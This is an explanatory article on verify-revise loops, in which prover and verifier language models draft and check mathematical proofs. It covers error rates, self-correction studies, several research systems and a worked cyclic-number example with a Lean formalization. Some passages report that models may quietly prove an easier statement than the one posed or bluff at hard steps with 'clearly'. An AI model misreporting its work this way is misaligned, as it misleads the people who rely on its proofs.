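# Verify-revise loops: pairing a prover and a verifier model to write mathematical proofs

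## What is a verify-revise loop, and why use two models instead of one?

A verify-revise loop is a procedure in which language models write and correct mathematical proofs. One model, the prover, writes a proof. A second model, the verifier, reads it and either accepts it or returns an error report, which lists each fault, its location and the evidence for it. The prover then revises the proof and the verifier reads it again, until the verifier accepts a draft or the loop reaches a fixed limit on rounds.

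The "two models" are often two copies of the same one. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025), which gave the loop its name, used OpenAI's GPT-5 as both prover and verifier, and the two copies differed only in their instructions. A second copy can catch what the first one missed partly because of how a language model produces text.

### How a language model writes a proof

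Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, so a proof of several pages takes thousands of these steps. The prompt, which is the starting text containing the problem and instructions, must fit into the context window along with everything the model has written since. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) bases its account of proof-writing systems on the fact that what the model does next depends on what is in the window, so the main job of the surrounding software is to put only the right text there.

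When a model writes a proof in one long session, its earlier mistakes become part of its input. If it writes a false lemma on page two, it goes on to write what plausibly follows from that lemma on page three. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, give this as one reason why a single long session is fragile on hard problems. Another is that the model may prove an easier statement than the one in the prompt without saying so. They also say that letting one session run longer brings sharply diminishing returns.

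A single answer is also limited by length. Current models write out their working before they answer, and this working has a maximum length. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. The model had at most 32,768 tokens for its working. Even a trivial fact could take a few thousand, and the first attempt at a problem almost always used them all. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had the same problem at 128,000 tokens in *DeepSeekMath-V2*: their model could often tell that its proof was invalid but had no tokens left to repair it. A loop gets around this limit because each new call to the model has its own allowance. Computation used to solve a problem after training is called test-time compute,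 and a loop is one way of using it.

Those limits date from 2025. Newer models have higher limits, but people now give them longer problems. Liu expects models to still need some external system whenever a task is longer than the context window.

### What the verifier looks for

The proofs discussed here are natural-language proofs, written in the ordinary prose and symbols of mathematicians. Formal proofs are written in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. They offer more certainty, but they are long and most mathematicians cannot read them easily. The kernel also checks only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that it means the same as the original theorem. A natural-language proof needs a reader to check it, and in a verify-revise loop that reader is another language model.

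Huang and Yang told their verifier to classify faults as critical errors or justification gaps. A critical error breaks the proof. It may be a miscalculation or an invalid inference, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would give 2 > 4.) A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks an adequate argument, such as asserting that a continuous function attains its maximum on an interval without having shown that the interval is closed and bounded. Readers may disagree about whether a small gap is a fault or just concise writing, but a large gap can invalidate the proof. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source system of proving and checking agents, reports that models tend to write "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify" at the hardest point of a proof, while spelling out routine steps at length.

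A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects. When most drafts are wrong, the false acceptance rate has more effect on how many of the accepted proofs are correct. Suppose a prover writes 1,000 drafts on hard problems and 100 of them are correct. A verifier with a false rejection rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 10% passes 80 of the correct drafts and 90 of the wrong ones, so 47% of the accepted proofs are correct. Removing every false rejection would raise that figure to only 53%, while cutting the false acceptance rate to 1% would raise it to 90%.

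In general, if *p* is the share of drafts that are correct, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

*p*(1 − *r*) / ( *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a* ).

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract *p* from this quantity and call the result the verifier gain, which is 37 percentage points in the first case above. They tested the formula on 144 pairings of a solving model with a checking model, allowing the solver up to ten attempts per problem, and it predicted the actual improvement well. The formula applies to a solver that starts afresh after each rejection. In a verify-revise loop, the prover has read the verifier's objections, so *p* and *a* can both change from round to round. The prover may write better drafts, or it may only avoid the faults that this verifier notices. The formula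 is still relevant to research mathematics because *p* is smaller for harder problems, so a larger share of the accepted proofs are wrong at the same error rates.

### Is checking easier than finding?

The loop rests on the premise that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Similarly, a Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but checking the solution takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues found this pattern in language models too. Across nine sets of problems, a checking model helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less with questions of factual or specialist knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

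A prose proof falls between these. Its reader must supply missing steps, recall the cited theorems and check that their conditions hold, and none of this is as mechanical as scanning a grid. Lu and colleagues tested final answers rather than proofs, so their result does not settle the question for proofs. Shao and colleagues did work with proofs, and they observed the opposite. Models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws, and checking had no advantage over writing. They therefore trained a model to check proofs, using proofs that mathematicians had scored.

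"Checking" also covers two jobs, finding an error and confirming one that somebody else has pointed out. Shao and colleagues found the second easier for models to learn. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen and colleagues (2023) had already reported that models that failed to locate a mistake in a chain of reasoning could often fix it once told where it was. This is a reason for error reports to give the location of each fault instead of just saying "wrong". It also means that the verifier has the hard part of the loop, which is finding the fault.

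### Models correcting themselves, 2023

The first loops of this kind used one model for everything. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, comment on it and revise it using its comments, up to four times. The gains exceeded 20 percentage points on tasks such as rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment, but were close to zero on mathematical word problems. GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed the same. The loop helped so little with mathematics because, in 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own work was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain on mathematics rose above 5%.

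*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) split the work further. An actor attempted the task, an evaluator scored the attempt, and a third component turned the score into written advice, which stayed in memory for the next trial. The method did well on programming and on simulated household tasks described in text. Much of its evaluation relied on signals from outside the model's own judgement, such as the results of running code or comparing an answer with the known one, and a new proof offers no such signal.

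Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then tested self-correction without outside help. Earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so right answers were never revised. Under that rule, GPT-4's score on a set of grade-school problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, the score fell to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 kept most of its answers, but it spoiled correct answers more often than it fixed wrong ones.

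Huang and colleagues also compared debate with voting on the same kind of problem. Several copies of a model debating one another reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Every later loop makes many calls to a model, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same number.

These models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe any model in use today. But Zhang and colleagues still cite the diagnosis as a reason to separate writing a solution from reviewing it.

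### What a separate verifier can and cannot fix

A model might fail to correct itself because it cannot recognise the error, or because something about the situation keeps it from doing so. To distinguish these causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished answer. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning corrected the error 64.5% less often, on average, when it was in their own answer. At that rate, a model that corrects 80 out of 100 errors in the user's message would correct about 28 of the same errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models already had the ability to correct such errors.

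This supports handing the proof to a fresh instance, which receives it as somebody else's work, but less strongly than the headline figure suggests. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from the user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Real errors are mostly harder to spot than planted ones, regardless of who appears to have written them.

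An and colleagues describe a related problem called context contamination. When one session both writes and checks a proof, the reasoning that led to an error is still in the context window, and the model tends to accept the argument again. Starting with a fresh context solves this problem, but in their early attempts, separate calls to the same model still missed subtle flaws, which they attributed to shared habits of reasoning.

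Lu and colleagues measured this similarity among 12 models from four families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more likely one was to accept the other's wrong answers. In their wider set of models, checking by a model from another family brought larger gains than self-checking. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work. One likely explanation is that they had already checked it while answering. Qwen3 models checked themselves unprompted in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for two older families, so the same model had already missed the remaining errors once.

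It is uncertain how far this applies to proofs by current models. The largest model in that study had 72 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. In the later version of their system, An and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check proofs by GPT-5.5, and experts agreed with the verifier on all 17 proofs it accepted. Using a different model also doesn't guarantee that errors will be found. Liu reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked a draft proof in number theory for twelve rounds and found no errors, while a verifier with a more elaborate procedure found one, even though it ran on an older OpenAI model. Giving the verifier a fresh context takes little effort, and there is a good case for it. A different model probably helps too, but how the verifier searches for errors may matter as much as which model it runs on.

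### Where the names come from

The terms "prover" and "verifier" are older than language models. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proof systems to the theory of computation in 1985. In these systems, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince an honest verifier with limited power that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions, usually with the help of random choices. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but no strategy gives a prover more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

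A simple game shows where the guarantee comes from. A prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

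A language-model verifier has no coin toss that guarantees a low error rate. People measure its false acceptance rate on a particular collection of proofs, and the rate may differ on another collection. Repeating the check also helps less. If a verifier has an independent 30% chance of missing the flaw each time it reads a wrong proof, only about 0.2% of wrong proofs pass five readings. But if it always misses the flaws in a fixed 30% of wrong proofs, those proofs pass no matter how many times it reads them. Real verifiers presumably fall between these two cases.

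The prover in a loop also differs from its classical counterpart in that it is usually no more powerful than the verifier. The verifier helps it by explaining what went wrong, which a classical verifier doesn't have to do. Le Duc and Liberti call the resemblance "just an analogy", and they planned further checks on their loop's output, with a person comparing the formal statement with the original and Lean checking the proof. That work took longer than they expected, and their report opens with a warning that none of its proofs should yet be taken as correct.

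## What happens in one run of the loop?

Le Duc and Liberti published their protocol in October 2025 and revised it in November. They call it Test-Time Verify-Revise, by analogy with the way people solve hard tasks. It has few parts, so it is a good example to follow step by step.

### The loop

The input is a theorem statement *T*, which consists of premises and a conclusion. In round *i* the prover writes a proof *P*ᵢ and the verifier accepts or rejects it. With a rejection, the verifier returns evidence *V*ᵢ of the fault and the position *p*ᵢ in the proof where the fault occurs. The next prover receives the proof, the evidence and the position, and round *i* + 1 begins. In pseudocode:

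```
given: theorem statement T, iteration limit N

for i = 1, 2, ..., N:
    if i = 1:   P[1] = new prover (T)
    otherwise:  P[i] = new prover (T, P[i-1], V[i-1], p[i-1])

    verdict, V[i], p[i] = new verifier (T, P[i])
    if verdict is "accept":  return P[i]

return "no proof found"
```

Le Duc and Liberti set the iteration limit *N* to 15 in all their experiments. The word "new" in the pseudocode means that every call goes to a fresh instance of GPT-5, which the program discards after one answer. The brackets therefore contain everything that one round passes to the next. In round 6, for example, the prover receives draft 5 and the objections to it, but not drafts 1 to 4. A single instance that did all the proving and checking would soon have filled GPT-5's context window of 400,000 tokens. Le Duc and Liberti also thought that a prover that remembered its wrong proofs might have trouble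 moving on to a new idea.

A run can also end because of too many "bad gateway" errors from OpenAI's servers; the limit is five. These errors are more likely on harder problems because the model works for longer. A run that ends without a proof is therefore weak evidence about whether *T* is true. A second run may also go differently, because the program picks the model's tokens partly at random. Le Duc and Liberti advise saving every valid proof, since the system may never find it again.

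### The three prompts

Every prover and verifier can run Python code. Each instance gets a system prompt, which tells it how to behave in general, and a user prompt, which contains the task. Le Duc and Liberti describe these prompts but do not give their exact wording.

For the first draft, the system prompt tells the model to behave like a rigorous mathematician, follow a set answer format, and concentrate on the proof instead of listing related literature. It also has extra rules for plane geometry. Such rules can determine the kind of proof the model writes. For example, the system used complex numbers to solve a geometry problem from the 2025 IMO because a prompt had told it to. The user prompt contains the theorem statement and repeats some of the system prompt's advice.

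For a revision, the user prompt contains the theorem statement, the previous proof and the verifier's feedback. The system prompt tells the model to first understand the core idea and structure of the existing proof, then repair it with the fewest changes necessary or, if it can't, write a new one. Small repairs leave the steps the verifier did not object to unchanged, so the prover has fewer chances to introduce new errors. But the prover has to decide for itself when to give up on the old proof, and it may keep patching an idea that cannot work.

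The verifier receives the theorem statement and the current proof, and must answer yes or no. If it answers no, it must briefly explain all the logical flaws it found, without suggesting how to fix them. Le Duc and Liberti give no reason for the ban on fixes. One possible reason is that a suggested fix would be new, unchecked mathematics, and the prover might copy it into the next draft because it came from the verifier. In the protocol every error report includes a position, but Le Duc and Liberti's description of this prompt doesn't mention one, so how precisely the report locates a flaw may depend on how the model phrases its explanation.

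The verifier must also reject any proof that appeals to the status of a result in the literature. Otherwise, a prover could "prove" a conjecture by claiming that someone has already settled it. The prover can evidently still quote known theorems, because one accepted proof that Le Duc and Liberti print in full starts from a published estimate in number theory.

### The second verifier

Le Duc and Liberti wanted to run several provers and verifiers in parallel, but OpenAI's prices and subscription limits restricted them to one prover and two verifiers, which work one after the other. The second verifier has a slightly different prompt from the first and is meant to find faults that the first one missed. With 15 rounds and three calls per round, a run makes at most 45 successful calls inside the loop.

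Requiring a draft to pass both verifiers can greatly increase the share of accepted proofs that are correct. In the earlier example with 1,000 drafts, one verifier passed 80 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones, so 47% of the accepted proofs were correct. If a second verifier has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, 64 correct drafts and 9 wrong ones pass both, and the share rises to 88%. Two instances of the same model with nearly the same prompt probably miss many of the same flaws, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

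The second verifier also rejects more correct proofs, 36 instead of 20 in this example. A false rejection doesn't necessarily lose the proof, because the prover gets another turn. But it uses up a round and prompts the prover to change something that was right.

### A constructed example

The run below is a constructed example, and no model wrote the drafts or the verdicts. It concerns cyclic numbers because Le Duc and Liberti tested their loop on 66 conjectures about primes and cyclic numbers. The conjectures are from *Conjectures about Primes and Cyclic Numbers*, in which Cohen (2025) asked which properties of the primes carry over to the cyclic numbers.

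For *n* above 1, Euler's totient φ(*n*) is the number of positive integers below *n* that have no common factor with *n* other than 1. Such integers are coprime to *n*. The number *n* is cyclic if *n* and φ(*n*) are themselves coprime, that is, if

gcd(*n*, φ(*n*)) = 1,

where gcd stands for the greatest common divisor. For example, eight numbers below 15 are coprime to it (1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14), so φ(15) = 8. Since 15 and 8 have no common factor, 15 is cyclic. But φ(9) = 6, and 3 divides both 9 and 6, so 9 is not cyclic. Every prime *p* is cyclic because φ(*p*) = *p* − 1. The name comes from algebra, where *n* is cyclic exactly when every group with *n* elements behaves like addition on a clock face with *n* hours.

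The statement *T* is that every cyclic number above 2 is odd. Pomerance mentions this easy fact only in passing in *Patterns for Cyclic Numbers*.

**Round 1.** The prover receives *T* and returns the draft *P*₁:

> (1) Let *n* be an even number. (2) For every even *n*, φ(*n*) is even. (3) So 2 divides both *n* and φ(*n*), and *n* is not cyclic. (4) Therefore every cyclic number is odd, including every cyclic number above 2.

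The verifier receives *T* and *P*₁ and returns "no", with sentence 2 as the position *p*₁. The evidence *V*₁ is that φ(2) = 1, which is odd, and that the draft gives no argument for larger *n*. The first fault is a critical error, and the second is a justification gap.

The theorem is true, but the proof depends on sentence 3, which is false for *n* = 2, though true for every larger even *n*. A careful reader could also notice that sentence 4 wrongly excludes 2 from the cyclic numbers, since gcd(2, φ(2)) = gcd(2, 1) = 1. A verifier with Python could compute φ for the even numbers from 2 to 8, which gives 1, 2, 2 and 4.

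The instruction to report all flaws matters here. If the verifier had reported only φ(2) = 1, a prover told to change as little as possible could have inserted "above 2" into sentence 2 and returned the draft. The sentence would then have been true but still unproved, and a strict verifier would have rejected it again in round 2.

**Round 2.** A new prover receives *T*, *P*₁, *V*₁ and *p*₁. It keeps the idea of showing that 2 divides both numbers, and it replaces the faulty sentence with an argument. The draft *P*₂ reads:

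> (1) Let *n* be an even number above 2. (2) If *k* is a positive integer below *n* and coprime to *n*, then so is *n* − *k*, because any common factor of *n* and *n* − *k* also divides *k*. (3) The numbers *k* and *n* − *k* are equal only if *k* = *n*/2. (4) But *n*/2 divides *n* and is greater than 1, so it is not coprime to *n*. (5) The numbers coprime to *n* therefore form pairs of two different numbers, and φ(*n*) is even. (6) So 2 divides both *n* and φ(*n*), and *n* is not cyclic. (7) Therefore every cyclic number above 2 is odd.

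For *n* = 12, the pairs are 1 with 11 and 5 with 7, so φ(12) = 4. Sentence 4, which rules out a number that pairs with itself, needs the most care. This step fails for *n* = 2, because *n*/2 is 1, which is coprime to 2. This is why φ(2) is odd and why the theorem needs the condition "above 2". Both verifiers output "yes", and the loop returns *P*₂ after two of its 15 rounds.

| Call | Receives | Returns |
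|---|---|---|
| Prover, round 1 | *T* | *P*₁ |
| First verifier, round 1 | *T*, *P*₁ | No; *V*₁: φ(2) = 1, and no argument for larger *n*; *p*₁: sentence 2 |
| Prover, round 2 | *T*, *P*₁, *V*₁, *p*₁ | *P*₂ |
| First verifier, round 2 | *T*, *P*₂ | Yes |
| Second verifier, round 2 | *T*, *P*₂ | Yes |

The verifiers in round 2 do not receive *P*₁ or *V*₁, so they cannot check the new draft against the old objection. They have to read the draft as they would any other proof.

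### Open conjectures and disproofs

The method uses two more GPT-5 instances when nobody knows whether *T* is true. Before the loop starts, a "context preparer" searches for references that may help. After the loop ends, a "refiner" determines whether the accepted text proves or disproves *T*. If the text disproves *T*, the refiner replaces *T* with its negation so that the statement matches the proof.

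If the statement in the example had been "every cyclic number is odd", a correct run would have ended with the counterexample *n* = 2. The refiner would then have changed the statement to "not every cyclic number is odd". These two instances each run only once per problem, outside the loop.

### From the accepted proof to Lean

In the final stage, the prover must translate the accepted proof into a formal proof π in Lean. A person compares the premises and conclusion of π with those of *T*. If they match, Lean checks π. Failure at any of these steps leads to rejection, even if the natural-language proof is correct.

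In the example, the person would have to read a formal statement like this one:

```
theorem cyclic_odd (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n)
    (hc : Nat.Coprime n (Nat.totient n)) : Odd n
```

The statement is that if a natural number *n* is above 2 and coprime to its totient, then *n* is odd. Even this needs checking, because the definition of the totient in Lean's library, which LeanSearch's *Euler's totient function* reproduces, counts from 0 instead of 1. This makes no difference for *n* above 2, because gcd(*n*, 0) = *n* and so 0 is not coprime to *n*.

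A small mistake in the statement could do more damage. If the model wrote `n < 2` instead of `2 < n`, the theorem would be about cyclic numbers below 2. The only such number is 1, which is odd, so the altered statement is true and Lean would accept a proof of it. Only the person can catch this mistake, which is why Le Duc and Liberti added the human check. They worry that people would be especially slow to doubt a wrong result that has a formal certificate.

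### What the correctness proposition guarantees

Le Duc and Liberti prove a short proposition about the protocol, assuming that neither the person nor Lean ever makes a mistake. If the protocol accepts a pair (*P*, π), where *P* is a natural-language proof of *T* and π is a formal one, then π is a valid proof of *T*. This holds because the person has confirmed that π has the same premises and conclusion as *T*, and Lean has confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises.

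The proposition does not cover *P*. The person compares only the premises and the conclusion, and Lean checks only π, so nothing in the final stage checks the reasoning in *P*. Le Duc and Liberti point this out, but they describe the protocol more loosely, treating the natural-language proof as valid once π has passed both tests.

A Lean proof can be valid even when the draft it was translated from is wrong. Suppose both verifiers had overlooked φ(2) = 1 and accepted the example's first draft, *P*₁. Lean would reject a literal translation, because sentence 2 is false. But the model writing the Lean code might instead use the correct fact, that φ(*n*) is even for every *n* above 2, and Lean would then accept the proof.

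Le Duc and Liberti think it is exceedingly rare for a faulty natural-language proof to lead to a valid formal one. They compare such a case to a mathematician's flash of insight and are glad that the protocol would save the result. Their own results may include an example. They report valid Lean certificates for five conjectures, but judged the natural-language proof of one of them (number 14 on Cohen's list) incorrect. Five certificates are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the case is a good reason not to assume that a valid certificate means the natural-language proof is correct.

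It is also unclear how much of that formal proof came from the model. GPT-5 was poor at turning its own proofs into Lean code, and in all but a few cases a person had to write almost all of the code. The proposition holds no matter who writes π, but a person writing the code may fix an error in the prose proof, which makes the formal proof partly that person's work.

To save effort, Le Duc and Liberti also told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to turn any proof step it could find on the web into an "axiom", which in Lean is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. According to Lean's reference manual, a theorem that uses a custom axiom is valid only relative to that axiom. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* page treats such a proof as incomplete. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a complete proof should use no axioms beyond the three standard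 ones.

With this shortcut, the guarantee depends on the axioms being true. Suppose Codex found a web page stating that φ(*n*) is even, overlooked the condition that *n* must be above 2, and entered the statement as an axiom for every even *n*. Lean would accept the reasoning of *P*₁. It would also accept a proof of any other statement, including 0 = 1, because the axiom implies that φ(2) is even, which contradicts the definition of φ, by which φ(2) = 1. The person checking the premises and conclusion would miss the problem unless they also checked the list of axioms.

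## What should the prover remember, and what should the verifier see?

Le Duc and Liberti's loop discards every model instance after one answer, and each new prover sees only the latest draft and the objections to it. Three other working systems make different choices about what to keep and what to hide. Huang and Yang built theirs for Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind built Aletheia for research mathematics, and a group mostly from Peking University built Rethlas for the same purpose.

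### Three working loops

Huang and Yang's pipeline uses one model in every role. A run has six steps:

1. The model drafts a solution.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft.
3. A verifier checks the solution and writes an error report.
4. The model reviews the report and deletes mistaken objections (this step is optional).
5. The model corrects the solution, and the run goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts or rejects the solution.

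Step 2 exists because the first draft almost always used up the model's reasoning budget. Huang and Yang found a random selection of first drafts poor. They say the second pass, which has its own budget, noticeably improved the solutions, but they don't measure by how much. The second pass mostly continues work that the limit had cut short, so this improvement doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2023 experiments, in which models that had finished their work often made their answers worse by reconsidering them.

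*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system that runs on Gemini Deep Think. Deep Think is a version of Google's Gemini that explores several ideas in parallel. In Aletheia, a generator writes a solution, a verifier judges it and a reviser revises it. This cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. Each of the three makes several calls to the underlying model.

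Aletheia can also return no answer. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. At exactly those rates, a mathematician checking its output on 100 problems would have about 11 wrong solutions to find. If it had answered all 100 but solved no more of them, there would be about 51. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer answers if they were more reliable, because experts have little time for checking. Huang and Yang's prompt similarly instructs a prover without a complete solution to present only what it can prove, such as a key lemma or one case, and not to hide the gap.

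*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Rethlas, whose prover works from "skills", written instructions modelled on mathematicians' habits. These include working out toy cases, looking for counterexamples, splitting the problem into subgoals and finding what several failed attempts have in common. The prover chooses which skill to use next instead of following a fixed order.

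The Rethlas prover writes its proof as a "blueprint", a document of lemmas that ends with the main theorem in its original wording. Each lemma has its own statement and proof, so an error in one can affect only the lemmas that depend on it. According to Liu, who helped develop Rethlas, the prover keeps one continuous context for the whole run, while each submission goes to a verifier with a fresh context. The loop accepts a blueprint only if the verifier reports no critical errors and no gaps.

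| | Huang and Yang | Aletheia | Rethlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who revises a rejected proof | The same model, using the error report | A separate reviser | The same prover, with its earlier work still in context |
| What the verifier reads | The problem and the written solution | The solution, without the working behind it | The blueprint and its references |
| Tools | None | Google Search, web browsing, Python | Theorem search and web search, with search off in odd rounds |
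| Condition for acceptance | The solution passes five checks out of five | The verifier approves | No critical errors and no gaps |

### What the prover should remember

A prover that is given only the latest draft and the objections to it may repeat an approach that has already failed. Suppose draft 3 uses induction and fails, and draft 4 uses contradiction and also fails. In round 5, the prover's input contains no record of the induction attempt, so it may try induction again.

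An and colleagues saw something like this on research problems. When a step was hard, the model tended to switch plans, and over many rounds it tried superficially different plans without resolving the hard step in any of them. They compared two versions of their system, QED, on two probability problems. In the simple version, the prover received the previous proof and the verifier's reports on it, much as in Le Duc and Liberti's loop. The prover kept changing strategy, solved neither problem completely and wrote at most 10 pages. In the other version, a planning agent first wrote a series of precise intermediate claims, and the prover had to follow that plan. This version produced proofs of 20 and 15 pages that experts accepted.

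That comparison is the closest thing here to a test of memory on natural-language proofs, but it is small. The second version also had agents that the first lacked, so the lasting plan may not explain all of the improvement.

There is a cleaner experiment for proofs in Lean. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. Lean's compiler reported the errors in each attempt, and the experiment varied what the prover could see of its past:

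- With only the last attempt and its errors, the prover was prone to repeating past mistakes.
- With the last five attempts in full, it proved significantly more theorems.
- With short notes that it wrote for itself and updated after each attempt, it did best. It proved 7% more theorems on average than with the five-attempt history, at 20% lower cost, and the results varied half as much between runs.

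*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports the same tendency to repeat failed proofs when each revision is based only on the latest feedback. Its remedy is an optional memory of failures, which also avoids rechecking drafts identical to ones that have already failed.

These results may not carry over fully to natural-language proofs, because a model verifier sometimes rejects valid proofs and Lean's compiler doesn't. If a verifier wrongly objects to a proof by induction, the prover may write down that induction fails and avoid the right approach for the rest of the run. A fresh prover would be misled only while the objection is in its context. Notes for a natural-language prover should therefore record both that an approach failed and why, so that the prover can reconsider the reason in a later round.

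Rethlas keeps more than any of these. The prover has a continuous context and searchable files for toy examples, counterexamples, failed paths and verifier reports. Liu argues that this carries intuition and partial progress over between rounds and keeps the prover from spending computation on old mistakes. The drawback is that the prover rereads the whole draft every round, including the proofs of lemmas when it only needs the statements.

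Danus, a later system from an overlapping group, reduces this overhead by having each prover load only the statements it needs. It also stores plans and dead ends separately from results the verifier has accepted, so a prover can look up a failed idea without treating it as established.

Discarding the prover's memory keeps the context short and makes it easier to leave a bad idea behind, but the prover may then retry dead ends. A continuous context helps it avoid those dead ends, but the context grows longer and bad ideas are harder to leave behind. In the Lean experiment, short notes worked better than either the last attempt alone or a longer word-for-word history, which supports a middle course. For natural-language proofs, designers still rely on judgement to choose between notes and a continuous context.

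### When to revise and when to start again

Like the revising prover in Le Duc and Liberti's loop, Aletheia's reviser can keep the correct parts of a solution, which a restart would lose. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A new attempt is then fully correct about 35% of the time. If a rejected draft has one wrong step and the verifier has located it, rewriting only that step succeeds 90% of the time. But if the plan itself cannot work, the model has to start over.

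The loop therefore has to distinguish a repairable error from a hopeless approach, which An and colleagues found models do badly on their own. In the version of QED with a planning agent, they gave this decision to another agent, the "regulator". If the plan is sound but the proof contains errors, the regulator asks for a new proof under the same plan. If the plan has gaps, it asks for a revised plan, and if the whole approach is flawed, it asks for a new approach. Each option has its own limit, such as three proofs per version of the plan.

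### What the verifier should see

Feng and colleagues separated Aletheia's verifier from its generator because they had found that detaching a model's final answer from its working, and adding suitable instructions, let the model identify flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may reward guessing or bluffing, or that a long stretch of working may act as misleading support for a wrong solution.

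The second explanation matches the context contamination that An and colleagues described. A model with the working in its context estimates P(correct | problem, proof, working), which can be much higher than P(correct | problem, proof) for the same proof.

The two explanations differ on whether hiding the working is always a good idea. If the model is bluffing, a verifier that could read its working might catch the bluff, for example by finding several failed attempts at a step described as "clear" in the final proof. Aletheia gives the verifier a new task and removes the working at the same time, so its success doesn't show which change matters more.

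Aletheia outperformed Deep Think on the same underlying model, even when Deep Think used more computation. But that comparison covers the whole system, including the reviser and the added instructions.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of a fresh context more directly, though not on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors under four conditions. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

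| What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the text, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The session that produced the text | 27.1% |
| The text and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The session that produced the text, plus a first review | 21.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same session. Its small lead over a single review in the same session was not statistically significant, though it would have been if Song had included one run whose records could not be verified. The reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every condition. So a fresh context probably helps, but in this experiment it mattered much less than the reviewer's limited ability to find errors.

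A verifier with a fresh context still needs the original problem statement, because models sometimes change a quantifier or add an assumption and then prove the easier result. QED's verifier compares the original statement word by word with the one the prover proved, and automatically fails the proof if it finds any discrepancy.

In *ReasFlow*, a system for applied mathematics (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the verifier also receives the lemmas already proved and the works cited, so it can detect when a draft relies on a lemma that nobody has established. It rejects any proof file that still contains pieces of the prover's working, so it checks the proof without the reasoning that led the prover to it.

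The case for a fresh context is stronger for the verifier than for the prover. If material in the prover's memory leads it to use a false lemma, the verifier can still reject the proof, and the loop loses a few rounds. But the loop accepts a wrong proof if the same material leads the verifier to accept the lemma too.

### What the verifier should write

Huang and Yang's verifier goes through the solution step by step and quotes the passage where each fault occurs. After a critical error, it skips every later step that relies on the error but still checks any independent part, such as another case of the proof. After a justification gap, it assumes that the step's conclusion is true and continues. A single report can therefore cover most of the proof without listing faults that merely follow from an earlier one.

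In the first draft of the constructed example about cyclic numbers, sentence 2 claimed that φ(*n*) is even for every even *n*, which is false for *n* = 2. Under Huang and Yang's rules, the verifier would report this as a critical error and skip sentences 3 and 4, which rely on it. It would therefore not report that sentence 4 wrongly excludes 2 from the cyclic numbers. If sentence 2 had said "every even *n* above 2", the verifier would have reported a gap instead, assumed the claim and found the error in sentence 4.

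The prompt also tells the model to act as "a verifier, NOT a solver" and forbids it to correct errors or fill gaps. Huang and Yang don't explain this rule, but the example suggests a reason. A capable model can explain why φ(*n*) is even for *n* above 2. If it supplies that argument while reading, it may conclude that the proof is complete even though the written proof omits the argument.

The Rethlas verifier is less strict. It lists critical errors and gaps but also gives hints on how to repair them, which may save the prover a round. The hints are less risky because the next verifier isn't shown them and checks the repaired proof from the beginning. Neither group reports runs both with and without hints, so it is unclear which policy works better.

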